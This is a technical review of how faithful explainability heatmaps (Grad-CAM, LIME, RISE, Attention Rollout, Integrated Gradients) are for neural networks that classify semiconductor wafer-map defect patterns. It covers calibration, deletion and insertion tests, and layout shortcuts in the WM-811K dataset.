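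One of these errors is an Edge-Loc map that the network labelled Scratch. Grad-CAM highlighted a group of failures at the bottom of the wafer, and the article concludes that this group led to the error. That may be right, but a Grad-CAM heatmap for the Edge-Loc class might have highlighted the same dies, in which case their location wouldn't explain why the network chose Scratch. Changing those dies to passes and rerunning the network would have been a better test. In another case, the network labelled an Edge-Loc map Random, and LIME highlighted an irregular group in the centre. The article treats this as proof that the network relied on noise, but then attributes the error to similar features near the rim, and the heatmap can't show which explanation is correct.

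The measurement concerns agreement between Grad-CAM and LIME:

A = 0.7 × IoU + 0.3 × r

IoU (intersection over union) is the area that both explainers highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights, and r is the correlation between their scores.

| Maps | IoU | Correlation | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, high agreement | 0.528 | 0.349 | 0.474 |
| Correct label, low agreement | 0.284 | 0.145 | 0.243 |
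| Wrong label | 0.319 | 0.002 | 0.224 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that agreement indicates how reliable a prediction is. However, they picked the maps in the top row for their high agreement, which partly explains the gap between that row and the others. The correctly labelled maps in the middle row score almost as low as the errors, so an engineer who saw a score of 0.23 couldn't tell whether the label was right. It would be more useful to know what share of all errors, and how many correct labels, fall below a given score.

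Even a high agreement score between Grad-CAM and LIME wouldn't establish that either is faithful, because they could agree only because both tend to highlight clusters of failed dies. The two methods also measure different things, so they could disagree without either being wrong.

### Temperature scaling

Lee and colleagues also corrected the confidence that an engineer would see next to the heatmap. Calibration is agreement between a classifier's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the maps that it labels with a confidence of 0.9, about 90% should have the correct label. Temperature scaling improves calibration without retraining the network. It divides every class score z by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

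confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a network gives a map scores of 4 for Edge-Loc, 2 for Scratch and 0 for Loc. With T = 1, which is ordinary softmax, the confidences are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. With T = 2, they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted labels and accuracy stay the same. Developers usually choose the T that best fits labelled examples kept out of training.

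To measure the effect, Lee and colleagues grouped the predictions into bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) × |accuracy in Bₘ − average confidence in Bₘ|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, and n is the total. Before scaling, the network was overconfident. In the bin with a confidence of about 0.6, only about 40% of the predictions were correct. Scaling reduced the ECE from 0.073 to 0.021, and the largest error in any bin from 0.209 to 0.068.

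Part of this improvement reversed an increase in ECE from an earlier step. To compensate for the uneven class sizes, the team had made errors on rare classes count more during training, which raised the accuracy from 93.9% to 97.8% but also raised the ECE from 0.036 to 0.073. The article's figure of 71% is relative to this higher ECE, and the final ECE is about 41% lower than the original network's. Because the ECE is an average over all maps, a rare pattern could be badly calibrated without affecting it much.

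Better calibration doesn't make the heatmaps more trustworthy. Dividing the scores by T also divides their gradients by T, and rescaling for display cancels this, so a Grad-CAM heatmap looks the same before and after. A classifier that relied on a shortcut could also be well calibrated, as long as the shortcut worked equally well on the test maps. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that reports "defect A (confidence: 87%)" and gives the pattern in the centre as the reason. Their calibration results support the percentage, but they have no comparable evidence that the classifier relied on that pattern.

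### Heatmaps scored against marked pixels

In *ABIGX*, Zhuo, Qian and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional network on four WM-811K patterns (Center, Edge-Loc, Edge-Ring and Scratch) and scored each heatmap against circled pixels that served as the correct answer. The circles enclose the failed dies that form the pattern. The researchers call these pixels the "root cause", but the term doesn't refer to the faulty process step here.

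Their explainer, ABIGX, is a variant of Integrated Gradients with a different baseline. The baseline is the defective map, altered within a set limit to bring the network's internal representation of it as close as possible to the average for normal wafers. The team compared ABIGX with ordinary Integrated Gradients, saliency maps (the plain gradient at each pixel) and DeepLift, which passes contributions backwards through the network.

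They used two measures of what they call correctness, which corresponds to localisation. Correctness AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen circled pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen pixel outside the circles, so guessing gives 0.5. The other is the sum of the scores on the circled pixels. Two further measures test consistency with the network. Insertion AUC is higher if confidence rises quickly when the top-ranked pixels of the defective map replace the corresponding pixels of a normal map. Deletion AUC is lower if confidence falls quickly when normal pixels replace the top-ranked ones.

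| Explainer | Correctness AUC | Score on circled pixels | Insertion AUC | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIGX | 0.839 | 0.524 | 0.859 | 0.040 |
| DeepLift | 0.812 | 0.541 | 0.806 | 0.053 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.814 | 0.477 | 0.796 | 0.052 |
| Saliency map | 0.571 | 0.298 | 0.623 | 0.236 |

ABIGX comes first on three of the four measures, and saliency maps do only slightly better than guessing on correctness AUC. The article shows four example maps but doesn't give a margin of error or say how many maps the averages cover, so the small gaps between the top three methods may not reflect real differences.

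The table also lacks an obvious comparison with a program that ignores the network and gives every failed die a score of 1 and everything else 0. On the invented map from the start of this report, with the six rim failures as the marked pixels, that program has a correctness AUC of 0.993 and places 86% of its total score on the marked pixels. Real maps have more stray failures, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table. But they suggest that a correctness AUC of 0.839 is unimpressive until someone shows how well the same program does on the real maps.

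Zhuo and Ge followed in 2024 with IG², and reported that it outperformed existing explainers on data that included wafer maps, photographs and handwritten digits. One of their illustrations compares baselines for a map with failures in the centre. They argue that contrasting the map with an arbitrary normal wafer produces noise, whereas their baseline picks out the critical features. The network helps determine that baseline, so the resulting image does contain some information about the network. But preferring the image because it isolates the central cluster assumes that the network uses the cluster, when the explanation is supposed to show whether it does.

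Grad-CAM sometimes highlights a region away from the defect, according to *Geometry-aware localization evaluation of Grad-CAM for wafer map defect classification* (Dudeja and Sharma, 2026), as cited by Tolani. That isn't surprising for a thin scratch, because a Grad-CAM heatmap can have very few cells.

Scores for different patterns may not be comparable either. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), a study of class activation maps (the family that includes Grad-CAM), uses a measure called lift, which compares how much of a heatmap falls on an object with how much would fall there if the heatmap were spread evenly. The objects in its images fill 44.4% of the area on average, and the maximum lift for an object of that size is 1/0.444, or about 2.25. On the invented wafer map, the six marked dies are about a tenth of the wafer, so the maximum is about 10. For a Near-full pattern, it would be barely above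 1. An average over several patterns therefore depends heavily on how many maps of each pattern the test includes.

### Why covering the defect does not prove faithfulness

A localisation score depends only on the heatmap and the outline of the defect. If the heatmap stayed the same but the classifier were replaced with one that had random weights, the score would not change. Faithfulness depends on the relationship between the heatmap and the classifier, so a localisation score can't measure it.

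With some explainers, a heatmap may land on the defect for reasons other than what the classifier has learned, even though they calculate the heatmap from the classifier. *SVD-Fusion CAM* reports that the heatmaps of LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, are largely insensitive to the classifier's weights. With Integrated Gradients, using a wafer without failures as the baseline is enough to confine the scores to the failed dies.

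The ABIGX study also includes an experiment in which localisation and faithfulness rank the explainers differently. It uses the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard benchmark for fault diagnosis in a chemical plant, with 33 measured variables and 14 types of fault. Zhuo and colleagues scored the explainers against the variables known to cause each fault. Saliency maps had a correctness AUC of 0.573, while Integrated Gradients had 0.415, which is worse than guessing. Yet Integrated Gradients was clearly better at finding the variables the classifier responded to, as measured by insertion AUC (0.886 against 0.732) and deletion AUC (0.043 against 0.133). This may be because the classifier recognised faults by their knock-on effects on other variables. On the wafer maps, Integrated Gradients beat saliency maps on all four measures, so localisation may be a tolerable substitute for faithfulness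 there, but one small table is weak evidence.

An accurate classifier may not be using the defect, because WM-811K contains other cues to the label, so a good explainer will not necessarily highlight the defect. Even a classifier that responds only to failed dies may respond to the wrong property of them. For example, its Edge-Loc score might simply rise with the number of failures, wherever they are. On the invented map, a faithful heatmap of that classifier would highlight all seven failures equally, and its overlap with the six marked dies would be six out of seven, or 0.86. The heatmap would be plausible, well localised and faithful, but an engineer would naturally conclude that the classifier had recognised an arc along the rim, when it took no account of where the rim was.

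### Why missing the defect does not prove the classifier wrong

When a heatmap misses the defect, the problem may lie in the explanation method rather than the classifier. *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization* (2026) compared two ways of producing heatmaps for four networks, using images with outlined defects. The raw activation map for one network, ConvNeXt-T, contained no useful information about location, but its Grad-CAM heatmaps localised defects better than those for any of the other three. Someone who saw only the activation maps might have concluded that ConvNeXt-T ignored the defects. Occlusion can also miss an arc of failures if either half alone is enough for the classifier to assign the label.

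The marked region may be wrong too. Cao and Tao describe a WM-811K map labelled Donut that has only part of a curve and no clear hole, and is hard to tell from Loc. They also describe a short Scratch attached to the rim that could pass for an edge pattern. An expert outlining the "Donut" must either mark the partial curve or imagine the rest of the ring, and the localisation score will depend on that choice.

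Sometimes the best evidence for a label lies outside the failed dies. The invented map is Edge-Loc rather than Edge-Ring because the dies along the rest of the rim passed. A heatmap that highlighted the left-hand rim would not overlap the six marked dies, but an engineer could accept the reason behind it. Similarly, the passing dies in the middle of a Donut distinguish it from a Center pattern. A heatmap that misses the failed dies may also be the first sign of a shortcut, so it is worth investigating, but the heatmap alone can't show which explanation is correct.

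A study with simulated data illustrates that knowing the true cause of a fault doesn't fully solve the problem. In *SHAP Analysis for Diagnosing Anomalies in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Figueroa, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) created 2,000 artificial production lots, each with a set of machine signals and an image combining 25 wafer maps. A network predicted each lot's quality, and SHAP, an explainer that divides a prediction among its inputs, calculated how much the signals and the image had each contributed. SHAP attributed 69% of the prediction to the signals when the fault affected only them, and 74% to the image when the fault affected only the wafer maps. When the fault affected both, SHAP attributed 78% to the signals and only 22% to the image.

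Figueroa and colleagues call this a limitation of their method, since an operator could overlook the fault in the wafer maps. But it might accurately describe the network, which could have relied mainly on the signals whenever they were abnormal. Researchers could test this by replacing the faulty wafer maps in such a lot with normal ones and measuring how much the prediction changes.

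## Do the highlighted dies drive the classifier's decision?

The direct way to test whether highlighted dies matter is to change them and rerun the classifier. Jia and colleagues did this for four networks they trained on WM-811K. For the two most accurate networks, removing pixels in the order given by Grad-CAM lowered confidence no faster than removing them at random. Attention Rollout and RISE did far better. But the ranking of the explainers depends on what replaces the removed pixels, and it also changes on photographs of factory products.

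### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests in the same article as RISE. For the deletion test, a program sorts the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap, removes them in steps and records the classifier's confidence in the class it first predicted. Deletion AUC is the area under the curve of confidence against the share of pixels removed. A faithful heatmap makes the confidence fall early, so a lower area is better. Here are two invented heatmaps for the same wafer map, with pixels removed a quarter at a time:

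| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Each step adds a strip 0.25 wide and as high as the average confidence at its two ends. For heatmap A, the area is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.25. For heatmap B, it is 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.7 + 0.45 + 0.2) = 0.55. Unlike B's, the first quarter of A's ranking contained most of what the classifier needed.

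The insertion test starts with an empty image and adds the most important pixels first. Insertion AUC is the area under the curve of the classifier's class score as pixels are added, and higher is better.

A single score is hard to interpret. A confidence that started at 0.5 and fell in a straight line to zero would also give a Deletion AUC of 0.25, although no part of the ranking was decisive. The tester therefore needs a reference score for the same classifier and maps. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a random order of pixels for this. Images with missing pixels look unlike the training data, so removing any pixels can change the prediction, and the score for the random order measures that effect.

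Deletion and insertion can also disagree because they measure different things. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss two closely related criteria. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the highlighted part remains, which should be small, and comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when that part is removed, which should be large. For the earlier arc of failures, confidence in Edge-Loc was 0.94 with both halves, 0.90 with either half alone and 0.10 with neither. If a heatmap highlights only the upper half, confidence falls by 0.04 whether that half is kept alone or removed, which is good for sufficiency but bad for comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

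A heatmap's sharpness also affects its scores. In *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), finer heatmaps slightly improved Deletion AUC, from 0.097 to 0.090, but worsened Insertion AUC, from 0.402 to 0.340. A sharp heatmap locates the decisive spot quickly, while a spread-out one brings in more of the supporting detail when the image is rebuilt from nothing.

### Four networks and 594 maps each

Jia and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet18+CBAM and DenseNet121, and two transformers, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny. They used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and kept each lot's wafers in the same set. They trained each network three times with different random seeds. One Swin-Tiny run failed to learn, with an average recall of 23% across the classes, so they replaced it with a run from another seed.

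Each run sampled 22 test maps from each of the nine classes, which makes 198 maps per run and 594 per network over three runs. Some wafers may be counted more than once. WM-811K has only 149 Near-full maps, so a 15% test set contains about 22 of them, and the three runs may well have used the same ones.

They used what they call each network's native explainer, the one that best fits how the network computes its class scores, which was Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three. They removed pixels in 20 steps by setting them to 0, the code for background. The last column of the table is the rank correlation between heatmap brightness and the positions of the failed dies.

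| Network | Macro-F1 | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Correlation with failed dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.853 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.015 |
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.849 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.037 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.792 | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.042 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.747 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.318 |

ViT-Tiny did much better than the other models on both tests. Removing its top 10% of pixels lowered its confidence by 0.49 on average, compared with 0.14 for DenseNet121, 0.09 for Swin-Tiny and 0.05 for ResNet18+CBAM. The gap was also stable across runs. On deletion, where lower is better, ViT-Tiny scored between 0.188 and 0.223, and no run with Grad-CAM scored below 0.413.

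The ranking of the other three is less certain. Swin-Tiny comes second on deletion but last on insertion. DenseNet121 is last on Deletion AUC but second when only the top 10% of pixels are counted.

The higher a network's macro-F1, the less faithful its native heatmaps were by Deletion AUC. One possible reason is that weaker classifiers make simpler decisions, which are easier to explain. Jia and colleagues tested this on the 140 maps that all four networks labelled correctly. The Deletion AUCs hardly changed, at 0.216 for ViT-Tiny and 0.452 to 0.554 for the others. Accuracy is therefore an unlikely cause, but ViT-Tiny may still use simpler evidence even when it is right.

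The averages also hide large differences between patterns:

| Deletion AUC by class | DenseNet121 | ResNet18+CBAM | Swin-Tiny | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 0.719 | 0.609 | 0.593 |
| Edge-Ring | 0.641 | 0.762 | 0.553 | 0.094 |
| Edge-Loc | 0.712 | 0.644 | 0.428 | 0.157 |
| Scratch | 0.428 | 0.596 | 0.440 | 0.348 |
| Near-full | 0.151 | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.189 |

ViT-Tiny has the best score in eight of the nine classes. The exception is Near-full, where failures cover the wafer and a precise ranking adds little. Its lead is small for Scratch, which is unfortunate because an engineer who doubts a Scratch label on an edge pattern would look at the heatmap. The high scores for "none" are probably a side effect of the test. A "none" map still has no defect pattern after pixels are removed, so the confidence in "none" should fall very little.

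### Grad-CAM against a random order

Jia and colleagues repeated the deletion test on one run of each network, with the pixels in random order and also with RISE heatmaps. The native scores therefore differ slightly from the averages over three runs.

| Deletion AUC, one run | Random order | Native explainer | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.130 |
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.091 |
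| Swin-Tiny | 0.475 | 0.440 | 0.096 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.480 | 0.221 | 0.093 |

With 198 maps, each native score has a standard error of about 0.02, so Grad-CAM's advantage of 0.012 on ResNet18+CBAM is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. On DenseNet121, Grad-CAM did slightly worse than chance. On Swin-Tiny, it did slightly better than chance on deletion but not on insertion (0.448 against 0.453).

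ViT-Tiny's random score is not much lower than those of the other networks, as it would be if the network's confidence collapsed as soon as any pixels were missing. This helps to rule out such a collapse as another explanation for ViT-Tiny's result.

The heatmaps make the poor scores less surprising. Grad-CAM on ResNet18+CBAM produced almost the same blob in the upper-left corner for all nine classes. On DenseNet121 the blob was usually at the lower left or lower right, and the two networks' blobs were rarely in the same quadrant for the same wafer map. Jia and colleagues saw this clearly only after they viewed the heatmaps without the wafer map underneath. In the usual semi-transparent overlay, the wafer's own pattern shows through the colours, so a nearly fixed blob seems to change with the defect. Published Grad-CAM overlays on wafer maps could mislead readers in the same way.

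The blob also scores well on stability, a third measure. Jia and colleagues rotated each map by up to 15°, shifted it by up to 3 pixels or added slight noise, then compared the heatmaps before and after. DenseNet121 averaged 0.891 and ViT-Tiny 0.845, where 1 means no change. But if the failures move, a heatmap that follows them must move too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that DenseNet121's heatmaps may be consistently unfaithful, so a factory shouldn't use stability as evidence of faithfulness.

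### Four cells or the wrong method?

Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to how directly an explainer draws on the network's internals. Attention Rollout uses the attention weights themselves, whereas Grad-CAM works back from gradients. Jia and colleagues also name coarse resolution as a factor and acknowledge that the two factors vary together in their comparison.

Resolution may account for more of the failure than they suggest. Swin-Tiny's final stage has only a 2×2 grid, and the two convolutional networks would have the same grid if they kept the standard 32-fold reduction. Smoothly enlarging four values to fill a square always puts the brightest area towards a corner, whatever the defect looks like. That would explain the blobs. It would also waste the first steps of the deletion test, because the corners of a wafer map are mostly background. If the wafer just fills the 64×64 grid,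 about two-thirds of each 16×16-pixel corner lies outside it, and setting a background pixel to 0 changes nothing.

This account is an inference from the geometry. Running Grad-CAM on an earlier layer, with 8×8 or 16×16 cells, would test it.

One of Jia and colleagues' experiments seems to count against the idea that the finer grid explains Attention Rollout's advantage. They applied Grad-CAM to the last layer of ViT-Tiny, where the patches form a 16×16 grid, and got a Deletion AUC of 0.492, about the same as deleting in a random order. They conclude that the advantage came from Attention Rollout and not from the transformer or its finer grid.

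However, that result may have a simpler explanation. ViT-Tiny calculates its class scores from the class token alone. The last layer's output patch tokens don't affect the scores, so their gradients are zero and a Grad-CAM heatmap computed from them is blank. A deletion test based on a blank heatmap has no ranking to follow, so it removes pixels in an arbitrary order. Jia and colleagues show a blank Grad-CAM heatmap for ViT-Tiny, which they describe as expected for a network that isn't convolutional. If they took the gradients at the output of the last layer, their experiment doesn't test how Grad-CAM performs on a fine grid. Taking the gradients one step earlier, before the final attention calculation, would avoid the problem.

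Grad-CAM can work on a vision transformer. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven explainers on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. Grad-CAM had a Deletion AUC of 0.336 (lower is better), against 0.413 for Attention Rollout and 0.512 for a random order. Part of its advantage came from being specific to the predicted class. Averaging the Grad-CAM heatmaps over all three classes worsened the score to 0.475, behind Attention Rollout. The network was only 57% accurate on 116 test scans and started from a large pretrained model, so the ranking may not carry over to wafer maps.

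A second experiment on ViT-Tiny is easier to interpret. Jia and colleagues used only the last layer's attention weights, without tracing them back through the other eleven layers. This gave a Deletion AUC of 0.367, between full Attention Rollout's 0.211 and the random score, so tracing the weights back made the heatmap considerably more faithful under this test. From the two experiments, they attribute about 42% of the total gap to direct access to the attention weights and about 52% to the use of all layers. The 42% figure depends on the Grad-CAM result for ViT-Tiny, so it would have no basis if that heatmap was blank.

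### RISE and the test use the same operation

RISE had the best score on every network, from 0.091 to 0.130, and its Insertion AUC was above 0.81 throughout. A small share of the pixels therefore determines the confidence of the two convolutional networks, and Grad-CAM failed to find those pixels. Its poor scores on these networks can't be explained by decisions that depend on evidence spread all over the wafer, which no ranking could capture. In one Center map that Jia and colleagues show, Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 highlighted the lower-left corner, while occlusion highlighted the central cluster.

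The result also means a factory does not have to choose a less accurate network to get a faithful heatmap. With RISE, the differences between the networks almost disappear.

It is uncertain how much better RISE is, because it sets pixels to zero to calculate its scores and the deletion test also sets pixels to zero to check them. *Believe The HiPe* (2021), which introduces another explainer that alters the input, says that such explainers should be expected to do well on these tests for that reason. Jia and colleagues attribute RISE's lead to probing the classifier directly and don't discuss the shared fill, so the concern is an inference for wafer maps. Testing the RISE heatmaps with a fill that RISE didn't use would be a simple way to address it, but Jia and colleagues tried a second fill only on the native explainers.

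Despite the shared operation, a good RISE score still means that the heatmap correctly predicts which pixels the classifier is sensitive to when they become background. It is still unclear whether the same pixels matter when they change in some other way.

### What replaces a removed pixel

Jia and colleagues' second fill was a blurred copy of the map. It changed the order of the networks:

| Deletion AUC, one run | Zero fill | Blur fill |
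|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny with Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18+CBAM with Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 with Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

ResNet18+CBAM now ranks first, and ViT-Tiny has lost its large lead. The article calls ViT-Tiny the worst, although by its own figures Swin-Tiny is marginally worse. Jia and colleagues conclude that part of ViT-Tiny's earlier lead came from how small, sharp highlights interact with the zero fill, and that a faithfulness score applies to a particular combination of network, explainer and fill.

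Their explanation is that blurring a cluster of failures leaves enough of it for the classifier to recognise. Petsiuk and colleagues had similarly rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in missing detail from the surroundings. They used it for insertion because adding pixels to a plain background creates sharp outlines that can mislead the classifier. For example, it might take an oval patch for a balloon.

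Blur affects wafer maps unevenly. If each die selected for removal takes the average value of itself and its eight neighbours, a die in the middle of a solid cluster of failures keeps its value of 2, so nothing has been removed.

By contrast, the topmost of the six rim failures in the invented map is surrounded by two background cells, five passing dies and one other failure. Averaging these with its own value of 2 gives (0 + 5 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 1, the code for a passing die. Blur therefore turns this rim failure into a passing die but leaves the middle of a Center pattern unchanged. Jia and colleagues used a wider blur, but it probably has the same imbalance.

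Zero fill has a different drawback. Jia and colleagues chose it because 0 already means background, but they acknowledge that zeroing dies inside the wafer can create maps unlike any in the training data. No real wafer has a hole where a die should be. Zeroing the six rim failures on the invented map turns a wafer of 61 dies into one of 55 with a gap at its edge. If the confidence in Edge-Loc then falls, the cause could be the missing failures or the changed layout.

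The hole itself can also carry information. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that the shape of the removed area strongly affects the results of such tests. In a hypothetical example, a tester following an accurate heatmap of a Donut map would cut out a ring. A classifier might still recognise the ring from the hole, and the accurate heatmap would then get a poor score. Jia and colleagues did not test for this effect.

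Transformers can avoid the choice of fill. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that blacking out pixels biases predictions, and that a vision transformer can instead omit the tokens for the removed patches. A convolutional network can't do this because it needs a complete grid. Poolpol and colleagues found that a similar technique, blocking attention to the removed patches, made a large difference. With a black fill, all the explainers scored between 0.346 and 0.358 and a random order scored 0.355, so the test did not distinguish the explainers from a random order. With blocked attention, the explainers scored between 0.336 and 0.417 and the random order scored 0.512.

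Wafer maps also allow a fill that changes a failed die to a passing one, which photographs lack. The result is still a possible wafer map with the same layout. Zhuo and colleagues came close to this with their normal-map fill, and the Deletion AUC of 0.052 for Integrated Gradients in that test suggests that gradients can produce a good ranking under some conditions. The figure isn't comparable with the 0.211 for ViT-Tiny, since the fill, the network and the number of classes all differ. It may also make Integrated Gradients look better than it is, because the method used a normal wafer map as its baseline and the test used one as its fill, much as RISE and zero fill share an operation.

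Changing failures to passes also can't test whether the passing dies or the background matter. That would require changing passes to failures or altering the layout. The tester also has to change whole dies, because a typical die covers about six pixels after the map is resized to 64×64 pixels, and changing only some of them produces a die that has partly failed.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such tests should depend on what users are meant to learn from the explanation. An engineer who sees a highlighted arc will probably conclude that the classifier chose Edge-Loc because those dies failed. The natural comparison is therefore with the same wafer map in which those dies pass, but neither zero fill nor blur fill produces that map.

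### Photographs of carpets and transistors

Jia and colleagues also ran their tests on MVTec AD, a public collection of 5,354 photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, including carpet, leather and transistors. Unlike WM-811K, it includes defect outlines. They took the same four types of network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained them to sort the MVTec AD photographs into good and defective. They used one run per network and 200 photographs of defective items. They measured the overlap between heatmap and outline as IoU.

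| Network | Native Deletion AUC | RISE Deletion AUC | Overlap of native heatmap with defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 |

The results are almost the opposite of those for wafer maps. ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout has the worst native Deletion AUC, and Grad-CAM beats RISE on the other three networks. RISE still scored poorly with finer masks, which shows that a method can use the same zero fill as the test and still do badly.

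ViT-Tiny's heatmaps nevertheless overlap the true defects best. Jia and colleagues therefore warn against treating localisation and faithfulness as interchangeable. The overlap figures are rough because the researchers counted the brighter half of each heatmap as highlighted. If a defect fills a tenth of the photograph, a highlighted region covering half the photograph can't score above 0.2, even if it contains the whole defect.

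Jia and colleagues offer several reasons for the reversal, including the pretraining, the different task and ViT-Tiny's lower accuracy, but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Resolution may be another reason. These photographs measure 256×256 pixels, so a 32-fold reduction leaves Grad-CAM with 8×8 cells instead of 2×2. Grad-CAM would plausibly do better with 64 cells than with four, but too much else changed to isolate the effect of resolution.

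The deletion test may also work poorly for this task. A photograph with black patches looks damaged, so a classifier may keep classifying it as defective after the real defect has been removed. DenseNet121's scores are consistent with this. With RISE, its Deletion AUC was 0.938 and its Insertion AUC 0.937, so its confidence in "defective" stayed high on average whether pixels were being removed from the photograph or added to an empty one. If the classifier does treat blank areas as damage, a high Deletion AUC reflects that reaction more than whether the heatmap found the defect.

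## What else in the data could the classifier be relying on?

A network can sort WM-811K maps into defect patterns far better than chance using only the wafer layout, with no information about which dies failed. Tolani trained one this way, and it reached a macro-F1 of 0.383, compared with 0.856 for an identical network trained on the full maps. The number of failures and their distance from the centre also predict much of the label. These cues are properties of the whole map, so heatmaps and deletion tests, which rank individual locations, can easily miss them. Test scores may also be too high because closely related wafers appear in both the training and test data.

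### Four versions of each wafer map

Tolani used the WM-811K maps that carry one of the eight defect patterns and left out the "none" class. Removing six maps with contradictory labels left 25,513. Each of them then had four versions:

- Layout-only changes every failed die to a passing one.
- Global-shuffle keeps the number of failures but moves them to random dies anywhere on the wafer.
- Radial-shuffle divides the wafer into eight circular bands of equal width and moves each failure to a random die in the same band.
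- Original leaves the map as it was.

Here is an invented wafer with three failures on its right-hand rim, using three bands instead of eight:

```
Original      Radial-shuffle   Global-shuffle   Layout-only

0 1 1 1 0     0 1 2 1 0        0 1 1 1 0        0 1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1 2     1 1 1 1 1        1 1 2 1 1        1 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1 2     2 1 1 1 1        1 1 1 1 1        1 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1 2     1 1 1 1 2        2 1 1 2 1        1 1 1 1 1
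0 1 1 1 0     0 1 1 1 0        0 1 1 1 0        0 1 1 1 0
```

The bands are the centre die, the eight dies around it and the 12 dies on the rim. Radial-shuffle leaves all three failures on the rim but breaks up the cluster, so the map could look like a sparse Edge-Ring pattern.

Tolani trained separate networks on each version, all with the same eight-layer convolutional design. The input had two channels, one marking where the dies are and the other marking which dies failed. Tolani used three data splits and three random seeds, for a total of 36 training runs.

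| Version | What the network can use | Macro-F1 | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout-only | Layout | 0.383 | 0.366–0.399 | 55% |
| Global-shuffle | Layout and number of failures | 0.580 | 0.567–0.593 | 64% |
| Radial-shuffle | Layout and number of failures in each band | 0.744 | 0.734–0.753 | 79% |
| Original | Everything | 0.856 | 0.848–0.864 | 90% |

Guessing labels at random, in proportion to their frequency, would give a macro-F1 of 0.125. Always answering Edge-Ring, the most common pattern, would be right on 38% of the maps. The four versions ranked in the same order with every seed.

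### Edge-Ring, Near-full and Scratch

The averages combine patterns that depend on very different information. These are the F1 scores for each class:

| Pattern | Layout-only | Global-shuffle | Radial-shuffle | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-Ring | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.943 | 0.972 |
| Center | 0.723 | 0.710 | 0.917 | 0.955 |
| Edge-Loc | 0.344 | 0.462 | 0.706 | 0.851 |
| Donut | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.773 | 0.825 |
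| Random | 0.287 | 0.602 | 0.754 | 0.893 |
| Loc | 0.225 | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.766 |
| Scratch | 0.207 | 0.276 | 0.348 | 0.699 |
| Near-full | 0.051 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.889 |

Edge-Ring is the most worrying row. The layout alone gives an F1 of 0.900, and adding the failure data raises it by only 0.072. The size of the class explains part of this, but always answering Edge-Ring would give an F1 of just 0.55. Tolani cites Edge-Ring as a class for which distance from the centre matters, as one would expect. Distance does help, but most of the network's score comes from the layout alone. Radial-shuffle also does little to a complete ring. If all 12 rim dies on the small wafer had failed, shuffling the failures within the rim would change nothing.

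The number of failures is nearly enough to identify Near-full maps, with almost no help from the layout. Counting failures is a good way to recognise this pattern, since it consists of failures almost everywhere. F1 is lower on the original maps than on the shuffled ones, which Tolani suggests may be because shuffling evens out noise. With only 149 Near-full maps, the difference amounts to roughly 20 errors and may not mean much.

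Scratch depends most on exact positions, as its F1 doubles from 0.348 to 0.699 at the last step. Suppose the small wafer had a scratch running from the centre die to the right-hand rim, with one failure in each band. Radial-shuffle could place the outer two failures in 8 × 12 = 96 ways, and only four of these form a straight line from the centre.

### Could the network be ignoring the layout?

The scores measure how much label information each version contains. The Layout-only network could learn only from the layout, but a network trained on full maps might ignore the layout and recognise rings from the failed dies. Tolani concludes that high performance on WM-811K does not come only from learning the exact arrangement of failures, but the experiment shows only that much of a high score could come from other cues. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to test the network trained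 on the original maps.

On Scratch, the same network design scored only 0.348 without the exact positions, so the network that scored 0.699 must have used them. It may not have recognised a line, but it did more than count failures in bands. The Edge-Ring score of 0.972 does not show the same, because the layout could account for most of it.

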